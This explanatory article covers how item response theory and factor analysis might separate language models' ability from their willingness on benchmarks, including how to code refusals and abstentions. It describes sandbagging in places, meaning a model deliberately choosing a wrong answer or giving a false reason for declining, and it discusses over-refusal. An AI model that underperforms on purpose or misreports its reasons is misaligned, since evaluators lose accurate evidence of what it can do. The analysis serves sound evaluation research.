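# Latent-variable models for separating willingness from ability in AI benchmark data

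## Ability, willingness and the models that estimate them

A latent-variable model is a statistical model that uses patterns in observed data to estimate quantities nobody can observe directly. Psychologists have used these models for about a century to estimate traits like intelligence from test scores. Researchers now fit them to large language models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare their systems. Most of these researchers treat a score as evidence of what a language model can do, but the score also depends on whether the language model was disposed to do it. Some researchers therefore try to use the same responses to estimate ability and willingness separately.

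A language model can score zero on a benchmark question, or item, for several reasons. On a multiple-choice toxicology question whose correct answer is C, for example, the model may have lacked the knowledge. It may have refused, meaning that it declined because of the item's content or a policy its developer had trained into it. It may have abstained, meaning that it declined because the answer is uncertain or the question has none. It may have made too little effort, writing a line of reasoning where the problem needed a page. Or it may have worked out that the answer was C and marked B on purpose. Evaluators call this last case sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability on an evaluation. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, add other causes, such as misreading the task or asserting things too readily, and point out that a single accuracy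 score hides the differences. Someone assessing whether the model could help a poisoner needs to know which of these happened.

### Ability as success given an earnest attempt

Ability is how likely a model is to succeed at a task if it seriously attempts it. Willingness is how disposed the model is to make a serious attempt rather than decline or hold back. Willingness is one example of a propensity, which is any stable tendency to behave in a certain way. Another is a tendency to flatter the user.

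Because the definition of ability contains an "if", ability is a claim about what would happen under conditions that the evaluation may never have produced. A model that refused every item in a chemistry set may therefore still have a high ability in chemistry. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) defends a similar definition, on which a model has a capability when there is some set of background conditions (a prompt, sampling settings and so on) in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". Trying means only that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at the task. The paper's behavioral test for trying is that the output should change when a relevant part of the input changes and stay the same when an irrelevant part changes. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then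 asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but it would still be 57 if the user changed 23 to 24, so it is not evidence of addition. To measure a capability this way, an evaluator runs many questions, discards the outputs that fail the test, and calculates the success rate among the rest, repeating this under several sets of conditions. The evidence gets weaker as the evaluator discards more outputs.

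This gives a simple account of safety training. Developers commonly train models to give responses that human raters prefer, after which the models produce much less hate speech, for example. Harding and Sharadin argue that, for most capabilities, such training lowers how often the model tries (its willingness) but doesn't change whether it succeeds when it tries (its ability). They point out that a little further training undoes the effect and that suitable prompts get around it.

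The account has trouble with a model that never tries. If safety training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt a task, the conditional might still be true, but most people would want to say the model had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin grant this, and suggest counting only actions "practically available" to the model, roughly those to which it gives some appreciable probability. An analyst also can't calculate such a model's success rate among attempts, because it would be zero divided by zero.

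Sandbagging also passes the behavioral test. A model might work out each sum and then report one more than the answer. It would give 58 for 23 + 34, 59 for 24 + 34, and 58 again when someone rewords the first question. These outputs track the input as the test requires, so the test would classify them as failed attempts at addition. An earnest attempt therefore has to mean something stronger than passing this test. Harding and Sharadin concede the general point that behavioral evidence is not enough to determine what an output is directed at, and suggest that determining this may require looking inside the model.

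A second account, *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026), reaches much the same conclusion by a different route. It treats both capabilities and propensities as dispositions, properties that consist in what a thing would do under certain conditions. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile, for example, because it would break if struck hard enough. The two kinds of disposition differ in which feature of the situation drives the behavior. For a capability, it is the demands of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum, and for a propensity, it is incentives, such as whether the user seems malicious or the prompt hints at monitoring. Measuring either one means holding the system fixed, varying the relevant feature and recording how the probability of the behavior changes. This produces a curve instead of a benchmark's single number. The curve for ability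 should fall as demands rise, but the curve for a propensity need not go steadily in either direction.

Voudouris and colleagues also insist on specifying what the "system" is. A model behind a content filter may still be able to write what the filter blocks, just as a glass in a padded box is still fragile. If a refusal comes from the filter, it describes the deployed product, and an analyst who attributes it to the model's own willingness is mistaken.

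### From a table of scores to a latent trait

Latent-variable models are fitted to a score matrix, with AI models as rows, items as columns and scored responses in the cells. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and, for each benchmark that allowed it, built a matrix with 1 for a correct response and 0 for anything else. These matrices can have far more items than test-takers, which is unusual in school testing. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, had 12 models and 41,871 items.

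Item response theory (IRT) is a family of equations giving the probability of a response from the respondent's latent traits and the item's properties. The simplest member, the one-parameter logistic model, is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here P is the probability that a particular language model gets a particular item right. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the language model's latent trait, which the literature calls its ability, and b is the item's difficulty, placed on the same scale. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When θ equals b the probability is one half. The two-parameter version adds a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the probability climbs as θ passes b:

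P = σ(a(θ − b)).

With θ = 1.0, b = 0.2 and a = 1.5, the quantity inside the brackets is 1.5 × (1.0 − 0.2) = 1.2, and P = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 0.77. If the discrimination a were 0.5 instead, P would drop to about 0.60, because the item would separate strong from weak models less sharply.

The analyst estimates θ, a and b from the observed matrix of zeros and ones by finding the values that make it most probable. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fits the two-parameter equation this way. The fit makes the usual assumption of local independence, which means that, given the trait and the item's properties, success on one item carries no further information about success on another. That assumption lets the analyst multiply the probabilities of all the cells. It seems doubtful when a refusal policy covers a whole topic, such as toxicology, because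 one refusal on that topic then makes the next more likely at any given θ.

θ, which researchers customarily call "ability," matches ability as defined above only if every response came from an earnest attempt. Suppose the model in the example attempts such items only 60 percent of the time, and the analyst scores the rest as zero. The observed success rate is then 0.6 × 0.77, or about 0.46. With a and b unchanged, that rate gives a θ of about 0.1 instead of 1.0, even though the model's ability is the same.

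The item difficulty parameter, b, has the same problem. As Voudouris and colleagues observe, a high b indicates only that many of the tested systems failed the item, and two items with the same b may be hard for entirely different reasons. By the same logic, models may fail one item because they are unable to answer it and another because they are unwilling to. The four-parameter equation that Zhou and colleagues use adds a floor for lucky guesses and a ceiling on the success rate of even a very strong model. The ceiling could account for some refusals, but it belongs to the item and is the same for every model, so it cannot represent one developer's models refusing a question that another developer's models answer.

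### Several traits, and factor analysis

The obvious move is to give each model more than one latent trait. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what evaluators should mean by capability, write the general form as σ(aᵀθ − b), where θ is now a list of traits and a is a matching list of weights, or loadings, for the item. With two traits this is σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b). (Because b now sits outside the multiplication, it is no longer the point on the trait scale where the probability is one half.)

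Let θ₁ be ability and θ₂ willingness, with both loadings 1 and b = 0. A strong but reluctant model (θ₁ = 2, θ₂ = −1) and a weak but eager one (θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 1) both have a success probability of σ(1), about 0.73. Because the equation adds the traits, more of one can make up for less of the other. This is implausible for ability and willingness, since being more willing doesn't help a model answer a question it cannot answer. This is one reason to model the decision to answer as a separate step.

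Factor analysis, the older relative of IRT, starts from correlations between columns of the table, often whole benchmarks instead of single items. It assumes that each benchmark's standardized score is a loading times a shared factor, plus a part unique to that benchmark. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on one factor and nothing else in common, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The analyst works backward from the observed correlations to the loadings, and adds factors when one cannot reproduce the table. (With several factors there is also a choice of axes, known as rotation.)

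In current data, one factor accounts for much of the variation in benchmark scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzes 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve of its benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, accounted for 79.4 percent of the total. That is about what the correlations imply, since twelve benchmarks that all correlated at exactly 0.79 would give (1 + 11 × 0.79) / 12, or 80.8 percent. The small excess over 79 percent is variance unique to single benchmarks, which the component includes along with the shared variance. This is why Zhu prefers factor analysis for questions about what benchmarks share.

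A factor describes how scores vary together, whatever the cause. Release date accounts for about half of the variance in Zhu's leading factor. If newer models are both more capable and less prone to needless refusals, that factor could combine both changes, and the correlations would not show which part reflects ability and which reflects willingness.

An analyst also can't count on benchmarks about willingness to form a single factor of their own. Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by the concept they are supposed to measure and compared how they rank models. Capability benchmarks often agreed as well across groups as within them, but safety benchmarks, which include tests of refusal, often agreed only weakly within a group. They suggest that the benchmarks may define the same concept differently, in which case two benchmarks of "refusal" would measure partly different traits. Hofmann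 and colleagues got worse results from versions with several traits than from one trait per benchmark. That is weak evidence about willingness, though, because they fitted their equations to 102 models that had not yet gone through post-training, the stage in which developers usually teach a model to refuse.

### Origin, unit and identification

Latent scales have no natural zero or unit. The two-parameter equation depends only on a(θ − b), so adding 10 to every θ and every b changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every a. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with an equation of the same form, using whole benchmark scores instead of single responses. It fixes the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, the commonsense test WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that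 scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, on its high setting, is at 2.65, which implies WinoGrande scores of about 83 and 93 percent. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty, then doubling them and halving the slopes, would put GPT-5 at 25.3 and WinoGrande at 20 with a slope of 0.5, and GPT-5's predicted score would still be about 93 percent.

Statisticians describe this as a failure of identification. A quantity is identified if, given the model's assumptions, only one value of it fits the distribution of the data. Schrimpf (2025), in the course notes *Identification*, asks whether one could learn the true value if one knew the true distribution of the data. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give the usual formal definition for a statistical model with parameters, which is that different parameter values must produce different distributions. Identification does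 not depend on sample size. If the data reveal only x + y, and the sum is 10, then x = 3 with y = 7 fits exactly as well as x = 9 with y = 1. A million more observations would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not help separate x from y. Learning from another source that y is 4 would show that x is 6.

If a benchmark scores both failed and withheld attempts as zero, the success rate on a set of similar items is the probability of an earnest attempt times the probability of success given one. This rate alone can't separate willingness from ability. A rate of 0.42 could come from a willingness of 0.6 and an ability of 0.7, from a willingness of 0.84 and an ability of 0.5, or from a fully willing model with an ability of 0.42. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, as in the x + y case.

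The missing origin and unit are a smaller problem, because GPT-5 would still have ranked above GPT-4 whatever zero and positive unit Ho and colleagues had chosen. Splitting 0.42 incorrectly between ability and willingness can reverse the order of two models, and changing the scale cannot correct that error. Correcting it requires more data or assumptions about how ability and willingness behave.

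### Capability as expected accuracy

One view defines a model's capability at a task as its expected accuracy over a stated distribution of questions, under stated conditions, which leaves no separate willingness to estimate. Jo and Wilson trace this definition to classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error that averages out to zero, and they argue that nearly all current benchmark reporting implicitly assumes it. Under this definition, a refusal counts as a failure. A model that scores 0.42 has a capability of 0.42, and if a different system prompt raises its score to 0.7, its capability under that prompt is 0.7.

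Interpreting a benchmark score as expected accuracy under the test conditions requires no account of trying and no invented scale, and the number is close to what a customer choosing a chatbot wants to know. This interpretation is least useful when conditions will change in untested ways, for instance when someone with access to a model's weights trains the refusals away. An evaluator then needs to know how well the model would do if it attempted the task, and expected accuracy under the old conditions is a poor guide to that.

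The choice of theory also changes results. When Jo and Wilson tested seven open models, average accuracy and IRT ranked them mostly the same way, but IRT gave one Qwen model a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions, even though its accuracy was equal on both tasks. They say no theory of capability is strictly better than the others, and they ask evaluators to publish a card stating what a higher score should mean, which sources of variation they averaged over, and whether the conclusions hold under another theory.

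The identification problem also affects expected accuracy. Language models respond to a question's wording as well as its substance, so Jo and Wilson add a term for phrasing to the true score. A benchmark that asks each question in only one wording measures only the sum of the true score and the phrasing term. Asking the same question in several wordings can help separate them, provided the effects of phrasing average to zero over the wordings used.

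## Recording refusals, abstentions and wrong answers

Before fitting a latent-variable model, an analyst has to decide how to record items that the language model declined to answer. The analyst can count them as wrong, drop them, or put them in their own category. This choice can determine which of two language models looks better.

Suppose Model A answers all 100 items on a test and gets 45 right. Model B answers 50 items, gets 45 right and declines the other 50.

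| Rule for declines | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 45% | 45% |
| Drop | 45% | 90% |
| Keep as a category | 45 right, 55 wrong, 0 declined | 45 right, 5 wrong, 50 declined |

If declines count as wrong, the two models tie at 45 percent, even though A gave 55 wrong answers and B gave 5. If the analyst drops the declines, B scores twice as high as A. An analyst who keeps the counts in the last row can calculate either percentage later, but nobody can recover the counts from a published score of 45 percent.

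The counts also let us split each score into an attempt rate and a success rate on attempted items. B's 45 percent is 0.5 times 0.9, and A's is 1.0 times 0.45. The 0.9 may not reflect B's ability on the whole test, because it comes only from items B chose to answer.

If B had to answer every item, it would get 45 right if it failed all 50 of the items it had declined, and 95 if it got them all right. These are worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest results compatible with the data when the analyst assumes nothing about the missing answers (and B's existing answers stay the same). Choosing a single figure between them requires an assumption. If B is as good on the declined items as on the others, it would get 90. If the items have four options and B would be guessing blindly, it would get about 57. The bounds show that B would at least match A under forced answering, but the gap could be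 from 0 to 50 items. Models that treat the decision to answer as a separate step add assumptions to narrow this range.

### Dropping declines selects the sample

A model that abstains when it is unsure leaves out the items it was most likely to fail. B's 90 percent is therefore not a fair estimate for the whole test, though it would be if B had picked its 50 items at random. Comparing it with A's 45 percent amounts to comparing scores on two different tests. If all of A's right answers fall among the 50 items that B answered, A also scored 90 percent on those items, and the two models did equally well on them. If A's right answers are spread evenly over the test, B did about twice as well on the shared items. The analyst needs the item-level matrix to find out.

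*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 language models as judges of other models' output. It gave each judge the same item under two differently worded instructions and measured how often the two verdicts agreed. In one task, the judge had to pick which of two passages was more relevant to a query about COVID-19. Over 1,000 calls, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 responses that the software could not read as a verdict. On the same prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 5 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused.

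Because of Sonnet's refusals, 130 of its 500 pairs of calls could not be scored for agreement. Agreement would be 0.486 if all 130 pairs had disagreed and 0.746 if they had all agreed. These bounds concern consistency, not accuracy, but they are calculated in the same way as Model B's. Bellibatlu and colleagues prefer this wide range to a single figure that depends on an assumption nobody can check. They also point out that rewording the instruction can change whether a judge answers, in which case dropping refusals would select the sample by something the experiment had altered. Here, though, selection had little effect on the comparison between judges. When they kept only the 187 of 250 items that all three Claude judges had answered under both wordings, no judge's estimate moved by more than 0.008.

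The damage is greater when refusals are concentrated in one group. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, examined tests for demographic bias, which often filter out refusals before scoring. They asked three small models about people who differed in nationality and mental health, and collected 720 responses to two sets of prompts. The filter removed 154 genuine refusals, all from Llama 3.1. In one set, Llama had refused 43 of 60 times for North Koreans and 20 of 60 times for Americans. In the other, it had refused 58 and 33 times, respectively. A bias test run after the filter cannot detect this difference in treatment.

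Including the refusals and scoring them like any other response did not help, because most of the tests that could separate biased responses from unbiased ones rated a polite refusal as unbiased. Without the refusals, one judge flagged responses about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as responses about Americans. With them, the ratio fell to 2.03, so the group that Llama refused more often appeared to be treated better. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias found in completed answers, which means recording refusals as a separate category. Their refusals come from one small model, so the size of the effect may differ in other models, but the scoring is flawed whatever the size.

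### When a label hides the cause

A separate category helps only if the responses in it are of the same kind. Safety evaluators often label responses as harmful or non-harmful, but a non-harmful response to a harmful request may not be a refusal. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) checked whether such responses were refusals. They gave models harmful requests in English, each with a link to a web page that offered direct help. They translated the page and told the model to answer in the page's language. An automated audit then sorted the non-harmful answers by what had happened in each case.

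For four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the audit covered 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi. Of these, 40.0 percent were genuine refusals. Another 51.5 percent were deflections, in which the model declined because of trouble with the language, or failures to produce a usable answer. The audit reclassified the remaining 8.5 percent as at least partly harmful. In Igbo and Swahili, refusals made up 17.9 percent, and deflections and failures 79.2 percent. For the larger models, refusals made up at least 70 percent in each of these languages.

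In a related experiment, an analyst who treated every non-harmful answer as unwillingness would have mistaken a lack of ability for a safety disposition. When Nawal and colleagues translated the request itself into Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole, the small models' average rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3 percent to 52.7 percent. The estimated share of refusals stayed near 25 percent, while failures to produce a usable answer rose from 8.2 to 22.0 percent. It is more likely that the models often didn't understand the request than that they became more cautious. In a separate test, they could summarize the goal of 99.2 percent of the English requests, but of no more than 48.4 percent in any of the four other languages.

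The boundary is unclear, however, because some answers were generic and of no practical use, which might mean that the model couldn't do better or that it was deliberately withholding help. If these don't count as failures, the 51.5 percent drops to 34.5 percent. No human checked the audit's categories, so the exact shares are less certain than the broad pattern.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If Bellibatlu and colleagues had counted Sonnet's refusals with its unreadable responses, they would have reported a 41.7 percent rate of failure to follow the answer format. The rate was 22.4 percent among the calls Sonnet did not refuse.

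### Ratios and the "hallucination rate"

Attempt rate and accuracy among attempts summarize the counts reasonably well when reported together. Model A attempts 100 percent of the questions and gets 45 percent of them right, while Model B attempts 50 percent and gets 90 percent of those right. Accuracy among attempts is a poor summary by itself, because a model could reach 100 percent by answering one question correctly and declining the rest.

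The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses other summaries for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading without a penalty for wrong answers rewards models, and the labs training them, for attempting every question. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) therefore penalizes a wrong answer relative to an abstention. If a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining earns nothing, Model A scores −10 and Model B scores 40.

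The test also has a "hallucination rate". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and questions the model did not attempt. Model A's rate is 55/55, or 100 percent, and Model B's is 5/55, or about 9 percent.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November 2026 rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was at 11 percent and Gemini 4 Argon at 4 percent. Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy when OpenAI released it, so the Gemini models' lower rates don't mean that they know more.

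The firm describes the rate as a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer, which would make it a propensity. But it also depends on ability. If r is the attempt rate and p the accuracy among attempts, and there are no partial answers, then

hallucination rate = r(1 − p) / (1 − rp).

Suppose two models attempt the same 80 of 100 questions and decline the same 20. One gets 60 right and 20 wrong, so its rate is 20/(20 + 20), or 50 percent. The other gets 40 right and 40 wrong, so its rate is 40/(40 + 20), or 67 percent. Both made the same decisions about when to answer, and the rates differ only because one model answers more accurately. The ratio also gives odd results at the extremes. A model that answers everything and gets 99 out of 100 right has a rate of 100 percent. A model that declines everything has a rate of zero, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* likewise notes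 that a model that only outputs "I don't know" makes no errors.

This affects rankings because Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10 percent and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5 percent, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Model A would score 4.5 index points on the two parts combined, and Model B about 9. A model that declined every question would score 5, more than Model A.

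The rate is more informative when accuracy barely changes. On an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. If both models had answered 50 percent of the questions correctly, for example, the newer one would have attempted about 76 questions in 100 instead of 96. The 51 percent is not comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59 percent, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed, added and revised questions between the two measurements.

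Two top models nearly match the example of A and B. Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, answered 68 percent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, then about 22 percent of its answers were wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 70 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. From those figures, it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong, and declined or only partly answered about 37 percent. If it had to answer every question, Carbon could therefore score anywhere from 59 to 95 percent. Fable's 68 percent is inside that range, so we can't tell from the published figures which model knows more.

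Fable's score may partly reflect another model's performance, because the firm tested Fable with a "fallback", a second model that supplies some of the answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded that Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9 percent of the AA-Omniscience questions in its test of the earlier Claude Fable 5. Another evaluator, Vals AI, was more transparent. It published one set of scores for Fable 5 that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

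### A coding scheme

A workable scheme gives each response one of four codes and leaves the question of right or wrong until afterwards.

| Code | When it applies | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | The model answers the item, even if it hedges | Right, partly right or wrong |
| Refusal | The model declines because of content or policy, or a filter blocks the response | Not graded |
| Abstention | The model declines because it is unsure or the item has no answer | Right if the item has no answer, otherwise not graded |
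| Unusable output | The response is empty without a refusal flag, cut off, incoherent or unreadable | Not graded |

These codes describe what a response looks like. If a model sandbags by marking a wrong option, its response is coded as an attempt, and a model may give a false reason for declining. The analyst should therefore keep the raw text and any reason the model gave. A deflection over language fits best under abstention, with the reason noted. An answer that opens with a disclaimer is an attempt, but the analyst should flag it because Kashif and colleagues found that disclaimers and refusals affected different groups. The record should also show whether the model, a filter or a fallback model produced the response. AI providers use different technical markers for a blocked response, and software that recognizes only one company's marker will record a refusal rate of zero for the others.

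One response per item can't distinguish a model that declines at random from one that always declines the same items. Suppose Model B declines each of 100 items half the time, at random. In a single run it will decline about 50, just like a model that always declines the same 50. With ten samples per item, Model B attempts each item about five times, so the analyst learns something about its ability on all 100. The consistent decliner still never attempts its 50 items, and its bounds stay at 45 and 95 however many samples the analyst draws. Even Model B's attempts could be unrepresentative if it tends to answer when its reasoning happens to go well.

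Human and automated graders will also make mistakes when assigning codes, and even small errors can change the results. If a grader codes one in ten of Model B's declines as wrong answers, B appears to have 10 wrong answers and 45 declines, and its hallucination rate doubles from 9 to 18 percent. Kashif and colleagues nearly had a similar problem because their original filter searched for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe and missed 20 Llama refusals that had a curly one. In that set of prompts, the error would have cut the ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.76 to 1.15.

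Researchers can correct for grader errors by having people check a sample of the codes and recording how often the grader was wrong. If the grader catches 90 percent of declines and never mistakes an attempt for one, dividing the 45 observed declines by 0.9 gives the true 50. It also helps to run an automated grader twice on the same responses to see how consistent it is. Bellibatlu and colleagues found one judge that gave identical prompts the same rating on a five-point scale only 63 percent of the time. The human check should cover each language separately, because graders can be less reliable in some than in others. When Nawal and colleagues had native speakers rate the harmfulness of responses, the automated judge matched their ratings exactly 85 percent of the time in English, 81 percent in Chinese and 78 percent in Hindi.

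## Extracting factors from pass-or-fail scores

Many published score matrices contain only passes and fails, so an analyst who didn't collect the responses can't sort them into attempts, refusals and abstentions. The analyst can only use the pattern of which models pass which items. If models that fail one dangerous-sounding request also tend to fail others, however well they do on ordinary questions, performance on those requests probably depends on something that performance on ordinary questions doesn't, which might be willingness. Multidimensional IRT and factor analysis can detect such patterns and show that a single trait can't explain them, but neither method can show that one of the traits is ability and another is willingness.

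A pass here means any response that earns credit on the benchmark. On a mathematics test, it is a correct answer. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, it is usually a refusal. On tests of over-refusal, it is a helpful answer to a harmless request that sounds harmful.

### Fitting several traits

In *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, Briggs gives the example of a reading test that draws on vocabulary, sentence processing and comprehension. Fitting a single trait to such a test can distort the estimates for both items and people. Multidimensional IRT uses the equation introduced earlier, which for two traits is P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b).

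The analyst first drops any item that every model passed or every model failed, because it carries no information about how the models differ. The analyst then chooses a number of traits and assumes how they are distributed across models. The traits are usually assumed to be independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, which sets the origin and unit of each scale. For a trial set of loadings and difficulties, the software calculates the probability of a model's whole row of passes and fails at each combination of traits, then averages over the combinations because the model's actual traits are unknown. It multiplies these averages across all the models and adjusts the loadings and difficulties until the product is as large as possible. It then estimates each model's traits from its row.

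Adding a trait never makes the best fit to the same data worse, so analysts need another way to decide how many traits to keep. They compare how well models with different numbers of traits predict responses left out of the fit, or use a criterion such as the BIC, which penalizes every extra parameter.

Analysts also commonly work in two stages, fitting the one-trait equation to each benchmark separately and then running a factor analysis on the resulting ability estimates. Suppose two refusal benchmarks each have a loading of 0.94 on a factor, and a test of over-refusal has a loading of −0.77. The factor implies a correlation of 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.88 between the refusal benchmarks, and of 0.94 × −0.77 = −0.72 between each of them and the over-refusal test. If the observed correlations are close to these, one factor is enough to explain how scores on the three benchmarks correlate.

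### Rotation

Let θ be the list of a model's traits and Λ the table of loadings, with one row per item. The traits enter the predictions only through the product Λθ. For any invertible matrix T,

(ΛT⁻¹)(Tθ) = Λθ.

An analyst can replace the traits θ with the mixtures Tθ and the loadings Λ with ΛT⁻¹ without changing the probability in any cell of the score matrix. Statisticians call this rotation, although T can also stretch or skew the axes.

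In the earlier example, the strong but reluctant model has ability 2 and willingness −1, and the weak but eager one has ability 0 and willingness 1. We can define two new traits from these. "Helpfulness" is ability plus willingness, and "caution" is ability minus willingness. The strong model has helpfulness 1 and caution 3, and the weak one has helpfulness 1 and caution −1. The table gives the loadings on both pairs of traits for three kinds of item, all with b = 0, where a pass is a correct and useful answer.

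| Item | Ability, willingness | Helpfulness, caution | Strong model passes | Weak model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chemistry question | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Hazardous chemistry question | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Easy, harmless request that sounds dangerous | 0, 1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

For the ordinary question, the strong model's total is 1 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 2 on the original traits and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 on the new ones. The other totals also match. An analyst who saw only the new loadings could reasonably interpret the traits as helpfulness, which raises success on every question, and caution, which improves answers to ordinary questions but makes a model more likely to refuse alarming ones. The two models would then appear equally helpful and differ only in caution, whereas under the original interpretation one has more chemistry knowledge and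 is less willing to use it.

Assuming that ability and willingness are independent isn't enough to separate them. If they are independent normal variables with equal variance, so are their sum and difference. This is another failure of identification, so more models or more items of these kinds wouldn't help.

Software usually picks a rotation that gives simple loadings, meaning that each item depends heavily on one trait and little on the others. One rule multiplies each item's squared loadings together, sums these products over all items, and chooses the axes with the smallest total. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items of each kind in the table. On ability and willingness, only the hazardous questions have two nonzero loadings, and they contribute 1 each, so the total is 100. On helpfulness and caution (rescaled to variance 1), only the other 200 items contribute, at 0.25 each, so the total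 is 50 and the rule chooses helpfulness and caution. If the same models were tested with 25 hazardous questions instead of 100, the totals would be 25 and 50, and the rule would choose ability and willingness.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab ran into a version of this problem in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which estimates four skills from whole-benchmark scores. The lab had scores for only 6 percent of the pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and many combinations of skills and loadings fit those scores equally well. At first, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. They produced a single set only after the lab assumed that human experts are at least as good as average people at every skill and that newer releases in a model family tend to improve. The lab also tried an equation in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once. This would suit ability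 and willingness better than an equation that adds them, but the fit did not converge.

An analyst can also fix the axes by deciding in advance which items load on which traits. A model built this way is called confirmatory, and its axes are only as trustworthy as those assignments.

### Reasoning, safety and dangerous knowledge

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of whether these methods can separate what models can do from what they are disposed to do. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, fitted multidimensional IRT to the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten test safety. The software had no information about this division, but the analysis produced two main dimensions that matched it fairly well, and did so again each time Ai2 repeated it.

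Ai2 then correlated the models' positions on the two dimensions with their benchmark scores. The table gives some of the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
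| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking or withholding dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

Models that score well on HarmBench have low values on the safety axis, so the axis apparently runs from safe to unsafe. This is not a problem, because reversing an axis together with its loadings is just another choice of T.

On WMDP, a weak model and a strong model that often refuses can get the same safety score. The benchmark asks multiple-choice questions that test knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause serious damage. In Ai2's version, a model passes by refusing or by failing to provide the knowledge. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts a correct answer on WMDP's biology questions as unsafe. A weak model that guesses among four options will get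 about 25 percent right, so its safety score will be about 75 percent. A strong model that would get 80 percent right, but refuses 69 percent of the questions at random, will get about the same score. Only the strong model could help someone cause serious damage if its refusals were trained away.

The correlation of −0.89 means that position on the reasoning axis accounts for about 79 percent of the variance in WMDP scores, so a high score among these models is mostly a sign of weak reasoning. Refusals could still have been common, because the correlation would also be negative if the stronger models refused less often. The four-axis index scores the same test in the opposite direction, counting correct answers to WMDP's chemistry and biology questions in a model's favor. Those answers help define its axis for scientific knowledge and reasoning.

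BBQ has a similar problem. One of its questions describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who is who before it can show or avoid age bias. A low score may therefore reflect poor reading.

The safety axis may be closer to a habit of refusing harmful requests in particular than to a general unwillingness to answer. WildJailbreak, another of the ten safety benchmarks, has 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that test for over-refusal. If the axis measured readiness to answer anything that sounds dangerous, the harmless prompts should also depend strongly on it. Ai2 found that they depend more on general reasoning. Ai2 also warns that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions, and the models it analyzed all date from March 2025 or earlier.

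### Refusal strictness

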